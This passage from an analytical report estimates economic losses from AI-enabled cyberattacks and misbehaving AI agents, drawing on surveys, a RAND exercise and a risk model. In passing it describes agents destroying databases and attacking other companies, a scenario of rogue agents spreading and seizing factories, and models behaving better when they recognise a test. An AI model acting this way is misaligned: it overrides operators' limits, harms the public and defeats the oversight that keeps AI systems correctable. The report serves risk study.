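Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to run a survey on how much AI could add to the yearly losses from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They invited 33 people, some of them cybersecurity experts and others "superforecasters", who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people answered in the summer of 2025 and 17 the following winter. The number of superforecasters stayed at 13, but the number of experts fell from eight to four, so the experts' median in the second wave was just the average of the middle two answers.

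The respondents compared two situations. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. The respondents were told to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

#### The calculation

The risk model divides possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch a major worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

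P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If two classes each had a 10% chance of attacking and the others had none, P would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Adding the two chances would give 20%, because it would double-count the years in which both attack. The model then multiplies P by the damage from one attack, which Halstead and Righetti set at $1 billion to $150 billion when they used the respondents' answers. They count only the first major worm of the year, since it might change the chance of later ones by prompting better security or inspiring imitators.

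On this calculation, the assumed AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss. Within each group, the upper end of the 90% uncertainty range is ten to a hundred times the lower end.

#### The direct answers

The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. With the assumed AI capability, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold to 41%, which implies a starting point of about 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled from about 5% to 15%.

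The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the total expected loss from worms in 2026 were much higher than the risk model's. The median expert estimate rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster estimate from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible, because losses from the two major worms since 2009 average only around $1 billion a year.

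Very unlikely disasters explain part of the gap. Even without further AI progress, the median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That chance alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly loss, at least as much as the yearly average from all major worms since 2009. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other changes the expected yearly loss by billions of dollars.

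#### How the survey has aged

AI seems to be approaching the assumed level sooner than respondents expected. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. It also developed an attack that takes full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any user action. Halstead and Righetti do not count this as an elite exploit because too few machines run FreeBSD, but they think a downloadable version of Mythos without safeguards might meet their standard.

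AI kept improving, so the respondents' higher estimates may fit the present better than their lower ones. But the public versions of the strongest models have safeguards. Most respondents thought safeguards would reduce the risk, especially from less skilled hackers, though they disagreed widely about how much.

The study's estimates also leave out important cases, including attacks that damage physical equipment and worms that can rewrite themselves as they spread, such as the one Guan and colleagues built. The study considers only attacks by people, groups or states.

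Even so, the damage figures are relevant to programs that nobody controls, because much of the harm from past worms was probably accidental. NotPetya hurt companies in Russia, the country that released it. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, suspects that it got out before its makers were ready, because its code had flaws.

### A survey of 272 AI experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much broader question: which of 24 kinds of AI risk could do the most harm between late 2025 and late 2030? They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

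For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts divided the points once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

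| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The study is unusual because it gives a separate figure for misalignment. Spread evenly over five years, 17% is a little under 4% a year. But the figure covers every way a misaligned system could do harm, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes through networks and infrastructure.

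Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the risks are probably related, and one event could fall under several of them. If the 18 overlapped completely, the chance would be 10%.

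The survey's numbers may well be too high. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated only the risks closest to their own work. Experts also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as they did in the worm survey. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the difference between those figures and the survey's comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one of the tournaments required 800 million deaths.

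The results are also hard to convert into money, because the scale puts a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the worldwide collapse of democracy at the same level of harm. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The gap arose when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

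Experts rated companies that supply computing, cloud services or data as only minimally vulnerable to most of the risks, and rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. Cloud outages are similar in that customers bear most of the loss. This pattern suggests that the companies best placed to limit a failure's reach may have too little reason to pay for doing so.

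### An exercise with rogue AI agents

Robot Insurgency, an exercise that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND, is the only one of these studies built entirely around misbehaving AI. The researchers wanted to find out what information, tools and plans the US government would need in such a crisis. They ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. In each two-hour session, the participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

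At the start of the story, a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

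#### Why not knowing the attacker was so damaging

The best responses to the different suspects conflicted, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

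Waiting for certainty is also risky, because an AI program that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week. Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down everything.

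It could realistically take more than a week to identify the cause, since OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The cause may be just as hard to establish when there is no attacker, as in the outages of November 2026.

The exercise's main weakness as evidence about the scale of harm is that the researchers wrote the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show how likely that spread is or how much harm it would do. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, but this partly reflects how far the agents had spread in the scenario. Participants also had only two hours and couldn't test whether a countermeasure would work. The results are better evidence about decisions, since people with relevant experience ran into the same problem in all four sessions.

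### Most of the figures describe misuse

| Study | Who causes the harm | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Business Blackout* | Hackers | Cost of one blackout |
| Lloyd's payment scenario | Attackers | Lost output over five years after one attack |
| GovAI grid study | People or states that use AI | What a $100 billion attack would require |
| Halstead and Righetti | People or states that use AI | Expected loss from worms in a year |
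| Saeri and colleagues | People, AI systems or both, depending on the risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
| Smith and colleagues | AI agents | How officials would respond |

Only the last two studies deal with AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, and neither estimates the financial loss from such behaviour. Applying the other studies' estimates to misbehaving AI requires replacing the parts that describe human attackers.

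A simple model of misuse is:

expected yearly harm ≈ actors × willingness × capability × damage

Here, "actors" is the number of people or groups who might attack, and "willingness" is the share of them who would try in a given year. "Capability" is the chance that one who tries will succeed, and "damage" is the average loss from a successful attack. Halstead and Righetti used nearly the same model but included the number of actors in willingness. They later wrote that a separate term might have been better, since a larger class of actors is more likely to contain someone willing.

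The counterpart for misbehaving AI is:

expected yearly harm ≈ deployments × rate of serious misbehaviour × chance that barriers fail × damage

#### From actors to deployments

A deployment is one AI agent at work in an organisation, with the access its operator has given it. The worm survey estimated that there were 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled professional hackers and a few dozen leading cyber states. There could easily be far more agents than hackers, and their number grows whenever businesses find them useful. A good count would include only agents that can change something important.

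#### From willingness to a rate of misbehaviour

The scarcity of large attacks in the past gives little reason to expect serious misbehaviour by AI agents to be rare. Fear of prison or retaliation deters criminals and states, but it does not prevent an AI agent from making a mistake, and an agent with a goal of its own might not share that fear.

A developer can estimate how often a model does something harmful by giving it a million tasks and counting, but nobody can measure the willingness of criminals or governments to do harm this way. The estimate may be too low if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would, or too high if the tests encourage harmful behaviour more than ordinary use does.

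#### From capability to the failure of barriers

A hacker has to break in, so the shortage of elite exploits protects systems that would otherwise be easy to enter. It doesn't protect a company from an agent that already has its credentials. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the live database without using an exploit. For such agents, the important question is whether narrow permissions, approval by a person or backups will prevent or limit the loss. An agent that starts without access needs a hacker's skills, so estimates of capability apply to it more directly.

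#### What happens to the damage term

Of the four terms, damage carries over best, because a wiped computer costs its owner about the same whoever wiped it. The average damage may still differ, since attackers tend to choose valuable targets, while an agent that makes a mistake damages whatever it is working on, which is usually less important. An agent that seeks to cause harm could choose its targets as carefully as a person would.

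Both formulas give only an average, so neither captures the larger tail loss when many agents run on one model and fail together.

### Which terms have data

The evidence is strongest for estimates of damage. Records of cloud outages, blackouts and computer worms show how much it costs when systems stop, often to within a factor of a few, but estimates of the worst cases are still extrapolations.

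Information about deployments probably exists but is mostly private. AI companies know how many agents run on their models, and their customers know what those agents can access. Stein's study of agents' tools gives some idea of how deployment has grown, but it counts tool downloads rather than agents in use.

Evidence on the rate of serious misbehaviour is poor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 incidents from social media, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period. If agents completed a billion tasks, the rate of reported incidents would be less than one per million. OpenAI found that ordinary product settings can reduce break-ins more than a hundredfold, so a rate measured in one setting may differ greatly from the rate in another.

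The chance that safeguards fail is the least certain part of these estimates. The AI Security Institute's test on a hardened network does not establish it, because nobody was actively defending that network. Companies learn about the failures that hurt them, but they seldom publish how many harmful commands their safeguards stopped. Without that number, even a complete list of accidents would not give a failure rate.

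### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a country has one million agents with access to live systems, and each seriously misbehaves on average once in 1,000 years of operation. That makes 1,000 cases a year. If barriers fail in 1% of them, ten cause real harm, and if each of those costs $10 million, the expected loss is:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million a year

Only the misbehaviour rate changes in the next two rows of this table, and the last row also changes the barriers:

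| Assumption | Harmful failures per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | $100 million |
| Misbehaviour ten times as common | 100 | $1 billion |
| Misbehaviour ten times as rare | 1 | $10 million |
| Misbehaviour and barrier failure both ten times as common | 1,000 | $10 billion |

If one unknown is off by a factor of ten, the expected loss rises from a minor nuisance for a large economy to the lower end of what Halstead and Righetti expect AI to add to the losses from worms. An error that large would not be surprising, since nobody has measured the rate in ordinary use. If two unknowns are off by that much in the same direction, the expected loss equals another NotPetya every year.

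Rare disasters add more uncertainty. Suppose one in 1,000 of the harmful failures turned into a $10 billion disaster. With ten harmful failures a year, this would happen about once a century, but it would add $100 million a year to the average, doubling the total. If one in 100 failures did so, such a disaster would happen about once a decade and add $1 billion a year.

Experience so far is too limited to show which of these is right. No publicly known accident with a misbehaving AI has cost $10 billion, but agents have been in wide use for only about two years. If such accidents happened at random, once every two years on average, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

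Some of the unknowns would be fairly easy to measure. At the invented rate, a company with 10,000 agents would see about ten cases of serious misbehaviour a year, enough to tell whether the true rate was ten times higher. It could also record how many of those cases its barriers stopped. But it would learn almost nothing about the once-a-century disaster. If that disaster happens, it will probably happen before anyone has enough data to estimate its frequency.
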